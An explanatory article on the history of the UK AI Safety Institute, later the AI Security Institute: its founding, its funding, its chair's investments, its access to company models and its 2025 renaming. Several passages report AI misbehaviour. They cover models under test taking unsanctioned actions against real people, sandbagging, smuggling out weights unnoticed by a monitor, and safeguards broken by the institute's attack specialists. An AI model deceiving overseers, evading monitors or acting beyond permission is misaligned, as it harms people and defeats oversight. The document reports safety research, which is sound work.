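# James Titcomb's reporting on the UK AI Safety Institute and its renaming

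## James Titcomb and the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute

James Titcomb is a technology journalist known for his work at the British newspaper The Telegraph. One of the larger British technology stories between 2023 and 2025 was the government's attempt to build its own team to test advanced AI. The team started in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute that November, and has been the AI Security Institute since February 2025. Both of the last two names are abbreviated AISI.

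Titcomb was a reporter at City AM, a London business paper, before he joined The Telegraph. He spent two years there as a business reporter and was later technology news editor and then technology editor. In August 2018 he became Silicon Valley bureau chief, managing five reporters. Roush (2021), in *Titcomb, Silicon Valley bureau chief for Telegram, becoming tech editor*, reported that he was returning to London as technology editor again ("Telegram" in the headline is an error). That notice is from June 2021, and it is unclear whether he still holds the post. This account draws on government papers, evidence to Parliament and other journalists' reporting, not on Titcomb's own articles about the taskforce or the institute.

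A foundation model is a general-purpose AI system, trained on very large data sets, that people can use for many different tasks, such as the language models behind ChatGPT. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that qualify change as better ones appear. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), added that an evaluation is not a pass/fail test. It defined "AI safety" very broadly, as understanding and preventing harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate, physical or social, and "AI security" much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems themselves against attack, theft and leaks.

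### A start-up inside a department

The UK government announced the taskforce in April 2023 in *Initial 100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*. Ministers committed £100 million and said that the taskforce would put the safety and reliability of foundation models first. While the taskforce had no chair, Matt Clifford, who chaired the government's research-funding agency ARIA, advised the prime minister.

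The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* named the chair on 18 June. Hogarth had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and since 2018 he had co-written the State of AI report, an annual survey of the field. He would report directly to the prime minister, then Rishi Sunak, and to the technology secretary. The government said it modelled the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which secured Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. Ministers wanted the same speed, with a chair who had delegated authority to take decisions without sending each one up through a department.

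Hogarth had unusual access to the prime minister, but he did not have a separate institution. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described itself as a start-up inside government, but it said in a background note at the end that it was functionally part of DSIT, which employed roughly 1,500 civil servants. The department's most senior official answered for its spending, its ministers answered to Parliament, and the usual Treasury controls applied.

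Hogarth gave the fullest account of the reasoning behind the taskforce at a House of Lords hearing on 12 September, transcribed in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). He said the core objective was "state capacity". When Britain had to decide how to regulate IVF and embryo research, he argued, universities and public bodies already understood the science. In AI, the leading researchers had left academia for private companies, which had the money and computing power, so the state had few people who could check what the companies told it. His example was the safety document that OpenAI published with its GPT-4 model. He called it an earnest effort, but it was still a company assessing its own work. He also thought some of the assessment needed knowledge the companies lacked. People inside the British state had spent their careers on cyber and biological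 attacks, but nobody had connected them with the people building the models.

The taskforce's advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Paul Christiano, a researcher on how to make AI systems do what their makers intend, alongside the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser. Baroness Harding, a member of the committee, pointed out that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and she doubted that a team of AI researchers could build guardrails for everyone else. Hogarth replied that he was eleven weeks into the job, that one board member was a practising GP, and that start-ups that try to do everything at once tend to get nothing done. He said national security came first, and the opportunities would follow once the risks were under control.

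Two other witnesses disputed the taskforce's design. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, supported the taskforce but described a known trade-off. A central expert group takes in deep technical knowledge quickly but struggles to spread it through the organisation around it, while specialists placed with front-line teams have the reverse problem. He also wondered why the defence ministry was not doing the security work. Ben Brooks, of the British AI company Stability AI, wanted more money for small, open models that ordinary firms could adapt, and pointed to France, which had put €40 million into open-source development. Lawrence's point seems stronger. A body can be central and specialised if its first task is to understand a few models from a few companies, but the taskforce's remit at that stage also included public services, where his concern was justified.

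The Vaccine Taskforce had vaccines to buy, and Harding asked Hogarth what he would buy. He said it was primarily AI researchers. She observed that £100 million pays for quite a lot of them, and he had ten at the time.

### Counting a team in years

Hogarth's published reports measured the team in years of experience and did not use the figure of ten. In the first, on 7 September, he wrote that when he arrived in June, the department employed one frontier AI researcher, with three years of experience. Eleven weeks later, the team had over 50 years of experience between them. In the second report, on 30 October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) put the total at 150 years and announced that it had tripled its research capacity in seven weeks. The official summary of that report, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (Hogarth, 2023), led with the same figure.

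Hogarth described recruitment as the hardest part of the job, and told the Lords that the people he wanted could earn ten times as much by staying in the private sector. Adding up years of experience gives some credit for seniority, whereas a plain headcount would have treated a new graduate and a professor as equal.

But total experience is a soft measure, and "tripled capacity" is a generous reading of it. The total is the number of people multiplied by their average experience, and neither figure can be worked out from the total alone. Fifty years among ten people is five years each. At the same average, 150 years would mean a team of thirty, but the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* put the technical team at just over thirty researchers in May 2024, more than six months later. Either the team barely grew over that winter or, more probably, the autumn recruits had more experience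 than the summer ones. The total may also have included people who were not full-time or permanent. Yarin Gal, the research director, kept his post at Oxford, and others came on secondment or to help with a particular piece of work. Hogarth did not explain how he counted such people.

The measure also covers only one kind of expertise. A biosecurity specialist from the intelligence world would add nothing to it, although Hogarth argued to the Lords that such people were essential. Nor does it measure results, since a team can have 150 years of experience and no working test for anything. The second report kept years of experience as its headline measure, though it also promised ten-minute demonstrations at the coming summit on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress.

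In October Hogarth wrote that the first report had committed the taskforce to tracking its progress by total years of experience. His September wording was looser. He wrote that *if* this was the metric, it had gone up by an order of magnitude. This affects how to read the figures, because he described the metric as a commitment only after it had shown a good result.

Even so, the taskforce grew from one specialist to ten in eleven weeks on civil service pay, which is fast for any government department. By May 2026 the institute had about 100 employees, and those below senior leadership could earn up to £145,000 a year, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprint of a New York Times report.

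### What the conversion changed

Sunak announced on 26 October 2023 that the taskforce would become an AI Safety Institute. The institute launched on 2 November, as the first global AI Safety Summit closed at Bletchley Park. Ministers said in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that they were putting the taskforce "on a permanent footing". Hogarth stayed on as chair, the advisory board moved to the institute, and the research team became its core.

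The institute was meant to be permanent, and in its founding paper the government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. This was a policy commitment, which a later government could revise without repealing a law. Legislation could have made it firmer, but Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told a House of Commons committee after that autumn's King's Speech that she did not expect an AI bill in the session.

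The functions became more definite. DSIT gave the institute three: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to carry out basic research on AI safety, and to pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. For the evaluations it named four areas of early interest:

- capabilities that could help someone do deliberate harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or acquiring weapons
- effects on society, including bias, manipulation and damage to democratic institutions
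- the strength of a system's own safeguards and security
- loss of control, meaning a system's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or resist attempts to intervene

The UK government later described the conversion as giving the taskforce "a larger mission", but in one respect the mission shrank. The safety research and evaluations moved to the new institute, while DSIT kept the taskforce's other jobs, finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities, as policy work. Hogarth had described to the Lords a sequence of risks first and opportunities afterwards, but the opportunities went to DSIT instead. This was probably a gain for the new institute, since it is awkward for a body to test a technology it also promotes.

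The taskforce had no legal powers, and it gained none when it became the institute. DSIT stated in the founding paper that the institute is not a regulator, will not decide what regulation the government adopts, and is not responsible for companies' decisions to release models. DSIT also said the institute would not certify systems as safe, because an evaluation may not reveal everything a model can do. Sharing information with the institute was voluntary, and its testing depended on access that companies had promised in 2023 but were not legally required to give.

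The case for building the institute this way is that governments need knowledge before they can write rules. In 2023 most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that made them, and no outsider could verify the results. DSIT argued that governments could not write effective policy for a technology they did not understand, and that only governments could run tests that touch on national security, because those need secret knowledge. The case against is that an institute with no power to stop anything depends on the goodwill of the companies it inspects. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all welcomed the launch, which suggests they had little to fear from it. The need for knowledge is a good reason for a government to start with an institute of this kind, but a much weaker reason to keep it that way. The Star reported in 2026 that the institute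 still had no regulatory power two and a half years on.

### Hogarth's investments

The obvious objection to Hogarth was that he owned shares in companies he would be examining. He had been an active investor in AI start-ups for years. Although he was an adviser with no legal power, his taskforce would choose partners, spend public money and judge whose models were dangerous, and any of these could change the value of his shares.

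The government had anticipated this. In a note to the June announcement, it said Hogarth had agreed to measures including the sale of personal holdings in companies that build foundation models or safety tools for them. When Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, raised the matter in September, Hogarth said he had gone through every investment with Sarah Munby, the department's top official. He added that there was "some definite lunacy" in taking an unpaid job and then selling valuable shares to do it. Stowell suggested that publishing the details would protect him as much as anyone, and he welcomed the idea.

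Publication was not immediate. Stowell wrote to the department on 22 September, and Munby (2023) replied on 19 October that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement of the measures, but that it was commercially sensitive and would stay private. She offered a meeting and a summary that named no companies. She also wrote that they "are putting in place" measures for each holding, so the work was evidently unfinished four months after the appointment.

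DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), a register last updated in February 2025, gives the details. The agreement had been in force since 14 June 2023, which the register gives as the date of his appointment, although a table on the same page has him starting on 12 June. Four holdings fell directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the AI companies Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth sold the first three and arranged to receive no personal gain from his Stability AI shares. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company that the department judged to be out of scope. That was prudent, since the taskforce's second progress report lists Faculty among its partner organisations. He agreed to take no part in procurement decisions where he had a financial interest, and not to pass non-public information to his outside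 interests.

The best part of the agreement is that Hogarth sold his shares at their June 2023 value, whatever they were worth on the day of sale, so he could not profit from any rise in their value after he took office. This mattered greatly for Anthropic, which was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and by the spring of 2026, The Star reported, could soon be worth $900 billion. Hogarth called the sale an "expensive" choice.

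The objection to Hogarth's direct holdings has a good answer, though the public waited too long for it. The objection is harder to answer for Plural, the fund where he remained a general partner and continued his normal business. He agreed to take no part in the fund's decisions to buy or sell companies directly within the institute's scope, and to hold no direct economic interest in those companies except as a minority passive investor in a pooled fund. These terms are sensible enough, but they still leave the institute's chair working in the industry that the institute studies, and the register will not reassure anyone who wanted a chair with no such ties. The government's implicit reply is that most people who understand frontier AI companies have worked in them or invested in them.

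Some critics looked beyond Hogarth to the people around him. In Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, the journalistic non-profit The Citizens pointed out that Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of the founders of DeepMind, had invested in Entrepreneur First, the company that Clifford co-founded, and that Christiano sat on the advisory board while the research centre he had set up was a partner of the taskforce. It also objected to the number of members with links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has paid for much of the research on catastrophic AI risk. The article doesn't show that any of these connections led to a bad decision, and selling shares would not change a shared outlook. The Citizens has a stronger case in its narrower complaint that DSIT did not respond when asked how its conflicts policy worked in practice and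 whether Christiano kept a financial interest in OpenAI, his former employer.

### The move of July 2026

Andy Burnham abolished DSIT when he became prime minister in July 2026, and AISI moved to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. When the institute's directors wrote to Burnham at the end of November (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), the foot of the page on AISI's website still placed the institute within DSIT.

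The same reshuffle produced the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, whose launch Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026) covered. It is a new body, not a revival of the 2023 taskforce or a fifth name for AISI. They are easy to confuse because ministers again cited the Vaccine Taskforce as the model and again gave the chair a direct line to the prime minister. The chair is Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser. According to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, the taskforce's job is to transform public services and unlock growth. Markson (2026), in *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce*, placed it in the same Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, where it reports to the cabinet secretary and to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI.

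The new taskforce seems to take up the part of the 2023 remit that AISI left behind, which was about using AI in public services and building up national strength. In September 2026, the government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that Leung would be both vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to Vallance's taskforce. She had joined Hogarth's team from OpenAI in the autumn of 2023 and become the institute's chief technology officer.

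## What access to AI companies' models meant

A testing body with no legal powers can test only what companies let it see, so AISI's work depended on what people meant by "access". Ministers and journalists used the word for several different things:

- *Ordinary use* is what any customer gets: a released model with its safeguards on, through a chat window or a paid connection for software.
- *Pre-deployment access* is permission to test a model before its release.
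- *Deep access* goes beyond what a customer gets. It can mean a version with fewer safeguards, the ability to retrain the model, or the model's weights, the numbers a network learns in training, which amount to the model itself.
- *A legal right* would let the institute demand any of these from a company that preferred to refuse.

A company can give officials early but limited access by letting them question an unreleased model through an ordinary chat window. It can also give them deeper access later, by sharing confidential details of its safeguards months after a launch.

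### The promises of 2023

In his *PM London Tech Week speech* on 12 June 2023, Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. The "or" meant that a company could give priority access without early access, for example by moving officials to the front of the queue for a model already on sale. A week later it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share, according to The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023).

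The government didn't know what access would mean either. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), the three chief executives had agreed to pre-release testing at a Downing Street meeting in May, but officials had negotiated only the wording of the announcement, not the technical details. After the speech, a small team in Downing Street was still working out whether Britain would get the models' weights, and whether the models would run on government computers secure enough for questions about classified material. The alternative was to test the models remotely on the companies' own machines, where company staff could watch.

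Officials asked for the models' weights. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property and giving them to one government would invite the same request from others. Officials then realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately conceded it had been a mistake. They also concluded that staying on good terms with the companies mattered more than pressing them.

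The two sides compromised on the remaining problem, snooping. The companies would not log the institute's tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers would type in harmless stand-ins instead of anything classified. Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that a model able to give detailed advice on a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one. Using stand-ins is a reasonable way to test general skill, but a weaker way to test whether a model has picked up a particular secret, which the secure government computers would have been used for.

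The taskforce also spoke of "deep model access", which sounds like more than Sunak had announced. This did not include the models' weights, which AISI still had neither the access nor the expertise to examine in early 2025. Later that year, according to the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards, which is the clearest public example of deep access. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, described these collaborations as voluntary. As of May 2026, however, the institute's researchers received no information about how companies train their leading models, according to The Star.

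The promise that ministers valued most came from a session on testing at the Bletchley summit, attended by ten countries, the European Union and ten companies. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the British chair's statement of the session's conclusions, records the participants' acknowledgement that models should be tested for dangerous capabilities both before and after deployment. But no company committed to giving AISI a model. The governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outside evaluations took place "for frontier AI models developed within their countries", under their own laws. OpenAI and Anthropic develop their models in the United States, so on this wording the American government had the first claim to see them tested. Britain could hope to collaborate, receive results where sharing was safe, and protect its own citizens once a model was in use.

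Donelan made it sound firmer a week later, when she told MPs that the summit had secured "an agreement on Government-led testing pre-deployment" and called this a game changer, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). Matt Rodda, who replied for Labour, asked how the government would compel a new company to join a voluntary scheme, and what would happen if a company no longer wanted to co-operate. Donelan answered that a law would take about a year and the next models would arrive within six months, which was a good reason to start without a law but did not answer Rodda's questions.

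### Counting tests

The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that companies wanted to know which tests AISI would run and how long they would take. This was a fair request, since a test of unknown length could delay a launch.

Politico's report that spring was more damaging. Four people close to the matter said that OpenAI and Meta, both about to release new models, had not given AISI access for pre-release testing. Anthropic had released several models in March and had not yet allowed such a test, but its co-founder Jack Clark said the company was working with the institute on how to do one. He called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

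Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's main relationship was with the US AI Safety Institute. He had a point about duplication, because if ten governments each wanted a few weeks alone with an unreleased model, launches would slow down and leaks would become more likely. But the British institute had around ten times the budget of the American one, so Clegg was proposing to rely on the weaker tester. The two institutes later tested models jointly, which removes much of the duplication.

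By November 2024, AISI had tested 16 models in its first year, according to Hersey's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (2024). TIME identified at least three frontier models that the institute had tested before launch (OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini Ultra). OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the tests of their models in documents published at launch. The account of the Gemini Ultra test relies on three unnamed people, two of whom said it had found no significant new risks. By December 2025, the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). These totals measure how much testing AISI did, not how much access companies gave it, because they include models that were already public as well as those that nobody outside the company had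 seen.

In January 2026 the government declined to say whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had provided their most recent models early. It was responding to a written parliamentary question, which assumed that Google DeepMind had done so with Gemini 3. Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on tests or access, because of commercial and security sensitivities (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

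Secrecy makes sense before a launch, when confirming a test could reveal a company's plans. It is harder to defend for models already on the market, which the question was about. The government also applied the policy inconsistently. That September, when the government wanted to show that companies still cooperated, a Cabinet Office spokesperson volunteered that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

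### Mythos and Mythos 5.1

The spokesperson was responding to a dispute about Anthropic. In April 2026 the company had announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in the world's networks. The Star reported that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement. Mythos was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, a task that usually takes a skilled human about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

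Anthropic released a later version, Mythos 5.1, to a limited set of approved partners on 1 September. Lucy Fisher and Madhumita Murgia of the Financial Times then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that AISI had not received it before release, although comparable American organisations had (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, later acknowledged the lack of access (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

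The claim that this had never happened before is less well supported. The Financial Times called it the first time a major model had been kept from the institute before launch, and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called it the first time for an Anthropic model. Both claims are hard to reconcile with Politico's 2024 report on the models Anthropic released that March. Outsiders can't check the years in between, because the government won't say which companies gave access to which models. It is safer to call Mythos 5.1 the first publicly known case since Anthropic began giving AISI early access.

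Anthropic gave no public reason. The best-supported explanation is that the American government wanted to test new models first. On 24 September, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The Office of the National Cyber Director had made the request, and one of the administration's senior officials justified it to Politico by saying "they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Consistent with this, Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement for Mythos 5.1 that only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use the model and that it was working with the US government to expand access in the US and abroad.

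In June, Washington had already cut foreign users off from two earlier models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, by imposing temporary export restrictions. Like Britain, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not get Mythos 5.1, though it began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks.

Nobody at Anthropic has confirmed that a White House order prompted the company to restrict Mythos 5.1, though Butcher (2026) stated this as fact in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, whose report came more than three weeks after the launch. AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release at about the same time, which casts some doubt on this account. The White House asked to test first, not for a permanent ban, so one guess is that AISI could test Astra because American testers had already finished with it.

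British officials told the Financial Times they feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies, which had begun to align with the Trump administration. From London, such a shift would be hard to distinguish from compliance with a US government request.

Another theory is that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 to punish AISI for being a critic. In July 2026, models that AISI was testing, including Mythos 5, took unsanctioned actions against real people outside the tests, according to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Anthropic has not connected its decision to those findings, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) pointed out, and there is little evidence for the theory except the timing. The theory also does not explain why ENISA did not get the model either. The American lawyer Preston Byrne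 blamed Britain's regulation of online speech, but nothing else in the reporting supports that explanation.

The Next Web suggested that the next launch would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) interpreted the White House request as covering these models too, but neither company confirmed this.

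On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request and that American companies could again give AISI early access. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Reuters credited the newspaper but named no reporter, so there is no basis for crediting the story to Titcomb. Butcher, also citing The Telegraph, added that the change applied to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and followed private lobbying by Narayan.

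### Voluntary or compulsory testing

The argument for voluntary testing is partly about speed, as Donelan told MPs, and partly that a company that wants help will share more than one complying with an order. AISI's specialists in attacking safeguards broke through those on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, The Star reported in May 2026. They pass such findings to the companies, which try to fix the problem and report back. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan described the same process of finding and fixing flaws with developers. It would be hard to write a law that produced this cooperation, because a company under a legal duty might hand over only what the law listed.

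The argument for compulsory access starts from the tester's dependence on the companies under voluntary access. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Irving told TIME, and he said this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary regime. The institute often didn't publish its results or say whether companies had acted on them. It cited security and intellectual property, which may well be genuine reasons, but a body that needs the goodwill of the companies it tests also has a motive to keep quiet. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said after the Mythos 5.1 report that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

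Newton-Rex is right about the weakness, but a British law would not have fixed this case. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. In 2024, such a law would have given AISI real leverage over a company that wanted British customers but was slow to cooperate. It would have done much less about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. If Anthropic did so at the White House's request, a British law would have left it facing conflicting demands from two governments, and as an American company it would probably have followed its own government's. Google DeepMind, headquartered in London, is the most promising target for such a law, but it too belongs to an American company.

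European experience also suggests that a law on AI is not enough to secure early access. The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess risks, among other duties, but it does not set minimum conditions for outside researchers' access, according to Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024). ENISA's long wait for Mythos 5 is only weak evidence, because ENISA does not enforce the Act. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute was the most pessimistic, arguing that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and that any British strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". The October reversal counts against his view, but it also shows how much Britain's access depended on a decision in Washington.

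Before the 2024 election, Labour promised a law to bring in "binding regulation" for the few companies developing the most powerful models. That November, officials still expected legislation to underpin the institute's powers, and Hersey reported that this would make it easier to work with more companies. No bill had reached Parliament by January 2025. In September 2026, more than two years after Labour took office, Stan still described pre-release testing as voluntary.

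According to Butcher, the legislation Narayan was preparing to announce that October would amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to tighten the rules on reporting AI-related security breaches. The amendments would apply to companies that run critical national infrastructure, and would not require a developer to show AISI a model.

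## Why "safety" became "security" in February 2025

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. Axios (2025) had reported the plan a day earlier, citing unnamed sources. The institute kept its initials and its chair, Ian Hogarth, and gained no legal powers.

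The UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced new work along with the new name. A criminal misuse team would study AI-enabled crime, including AI-made images of child sexual abuse, jointly with the Home office, the interior ministry. The institute would also assess the risks of frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. The press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Its most disputed line was that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

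In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle added that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. He had mentioned the Chinese company DeepSeek earlier in the speech, so he probably had Chinese models in mind. Britain would share the results with its allies but not with the public.

### What the two words mean

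The new name doesn't fit the definitions in the institute's founding paper of 2023, where "safety" covered almost any harm from AI and "security" meant only the protection of AI systems. Under those definitions, an "AI Security Institute" would defend AI companies against hackers.

Kyle used "security" in another sense, closer to national security. He gave no formal definition, but his examples make the meaning fairly clear: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In his speech he described criminals who used a live deepfake to mimic bank officials on a video call and stole $25 million. He also said that every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to attempts to bypass its safeguards.

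The choice of word hardly matters for weapons and cyberattacks. A model that helps someone make a nerve agent is both a safety problem and a security problem. But a model that marks down job applicants from one ethnic group harms them without anyone attacking anything, so its bias is a safety problem in the 2023 sense but not a security problem in Kyle's. The same is true of many wider social harms, such as people relying too heavily on chatbots for advice.

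Loss of human control fits awkwardly under "security" because there may be no hostile person behind it, but Kyle included it. He told the Munich audience that the institute's researchers wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems would be "catastrophic". In *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, MacKenzie quotes Brad Carson, president of the American advocacy group ARI, who argued that a country can't be secure when its AI is unsafe. That is true of weapons and loss of control, but less obviously of a biased hiring tool.

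### The government's case

Kyle argued that the new name corrected a misunderstanding. He said the institute had always worked on the most serious risks, and that bias had never been central to that work. Other parts of his department, DSIT, dealt with bias. He argued that the public expected such an institute to work on threats to the country, and that its name should reflect that.

Kyle (2025) made the claim about the institute's past most plainly in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament on 24 February, where he said the new name better reflected the priorities that the team had "always focussed on". Hogarth agreed, saying in the press release that the institute's "focus from the start has been on security". In the same release, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change".

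On the same day, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, explaining where the work on bias would go. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance (checking that AI systems are trustworthy).

Another argument in the Munich speech was that the institute's staff should not be deciding what counts as bias, because they were scientists and not politicians. I think this argument deserves more weight than it got.

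Scientists can measure much of what bias testing covers, such as whether a system makes more mistakes about one ethnic group than another. A state body that graded chatbots for political slant would face pressure from every new minister, but choosing which risks are "most serious" is also a political judgement.

### The critics

Critics argue that the institute's remit narrowed, even though ministers said its work was staying the same. They point out that the government included social harms, including bias, in the remit in 2023, then removed bias in 2025.

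Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research institute in London, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against the technology. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported his objection alongside Rishi Sunak's 2023 promise that the institute would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. Meyer (2025) reported in Fortune's *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute had invited applications for research grants on societal risks.

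Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics. He worried that the government would leave decisions about training data to the big internet platforms. He had some grounds for this, since the institute's founding paper had suggested it might develop ways to check training data for bias. But companies were still keeping their training methods from the institute in 2026.

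Bhatti disliked the announcement but did not want a broader safety remit. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, she argued that the institute was still too focused on narrow risks. She would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using AI.

### Comparing the lists of risks

The best test of both arguments is what the institute went on to study. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published after the renaming, describes its work in far more detail than any ministerial statement. The table compares the agenda with the 2023 evaluation priorities and the government's two descriptions from February 2025.

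| Risk | DSIT, founding paper, 2023 | UK government, press release, 14 February 2025 | Kyle, letter, 24 February 2025 | AI Security Institute, later agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Included | Included | Included | Included, details withheld |
| Cyberattacks | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not named | Included | Included | Included |
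| Manipulation of people | Included | Not named | Not named | Included |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Excluded | Excluded | No research strand |
| Loss of human control | Included | Not named | Included indirectly | Included |

The critics are right about bias. The founding paper listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination under societal impacts, one of its four priorities for early evaluations, and the later agenda has no strand on either. Hogarth's reply is accurate about the institute's emphasis, since he had told the House of Lords in 2023 that national security came first, but not about its remit. Kyle's promise that the work wouldn't change could still be roughly true if the institute had done little on bias by then, though its remit would still have narrowed.

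Excluding freedom of speech is stranger, because it was never one of the 2023 priorities. The closest were large-scale disinformation and harm to democracy. Ministers may have wanted to reassure people who see disinformation research as a step towards censorship.

Meyer went further than the other critics and wrote that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on AI "running amok". This was a reasonable inference from the press release, which left loss of control off its list of examples, but Kyle's speech and the agenda both contradict it. By then the institute had built a set of 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet. One tests whether a model can smuggle out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without another AI system noticing.

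Two more teams work on remedies. The control team assumes that a model might try to cause harm and tests whether monitoring and restrictions would stop it. The alignment team looks for ways to keep AI systems from attempting harm at all, and its first aim is to keep them honest even when they become far more capable than people. The agenda also covers "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. The founding paper had a single paragraph on loss of control, among its evaluation priorities.

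This work had become more prominent by the end of 2026. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in November. It warned that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham used the letter to argue for an international agreement under which humans always keep control of AI. In the UK government's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he called this an agreement on "AI safety" and said the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion.

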